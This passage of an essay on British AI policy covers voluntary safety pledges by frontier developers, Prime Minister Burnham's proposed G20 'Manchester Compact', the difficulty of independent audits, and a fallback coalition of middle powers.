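The day after the White House's announcement, LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had signed ten voluntary principles in Britain. These Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting King Charles held in Scotland. Four companies have thus made two sets of safety promises in two countries within ten weeks. The two sets can't conflict in law because neither is law, but anyone checking whether the companies keep their promises now has to check both.

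### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
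- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham's announcement followed a letter from the AI Security Institute, which told him it believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham has asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and has offered its expertise to other countries. This is probably the best example so far of a national programme leading a government towards international agreement, though not a pure one, because Burnham had also been talking to the heads of AI companies, some of whom were worried themselves.

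In Britain, treaty talks seem to be reducing the pressure for national law, the reverse of the fear that national programmes reduce the pressure for a treaty. In September, a parliamentary committee on human rights called for comprehensive AI legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated common international principles should come before further legislation, and that the government has no timetable for an AI bill. If the compact fails, Britain could still have neither a treaty nor an AI law at the end of 2027.

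The principle about independent checks will be the hardest to put into practice. Andy Burnham suggested in Parliament that independent experts might work inside AI companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about its safety work. A compact that only encouraged independent checks would leave companies free to do the same. Experts with a legal right to see the evidence could check more, but G20 members that have just endorsed the Carolina Principles may not want to create that right.

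G20 leaders would not agree on the compact until their summit in November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long to act, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a report by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the United States and China on board.

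If the larger powers stay away, Britain could fall back on a coalition of middle powers. In April 2026 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, but that this should not weaken its ties with the United States (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and argues that Britain should help them do so. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) recommends partnerships in which each country contributes what it does best.

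A coalition like this could not bind American or Chinese developers by treaty. Its members could, however, agree on one definition of a reportable incident, one set of tests and one format for the results, then ask for the same evidence before buying a model. That would answer much of the complaint about conflicting rules, and the United States or China could later adopt these standards without negotiating them from scratch. The coalition could also become a third camp with a third set of standards. Members could reduce that risk by building on the Network's guidance, which the United States has already accepted.

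National expertise would matter more in this coalition than in the G20, because the coalition's members would have little else to offer one another. But only a few of them would need to write the tests.
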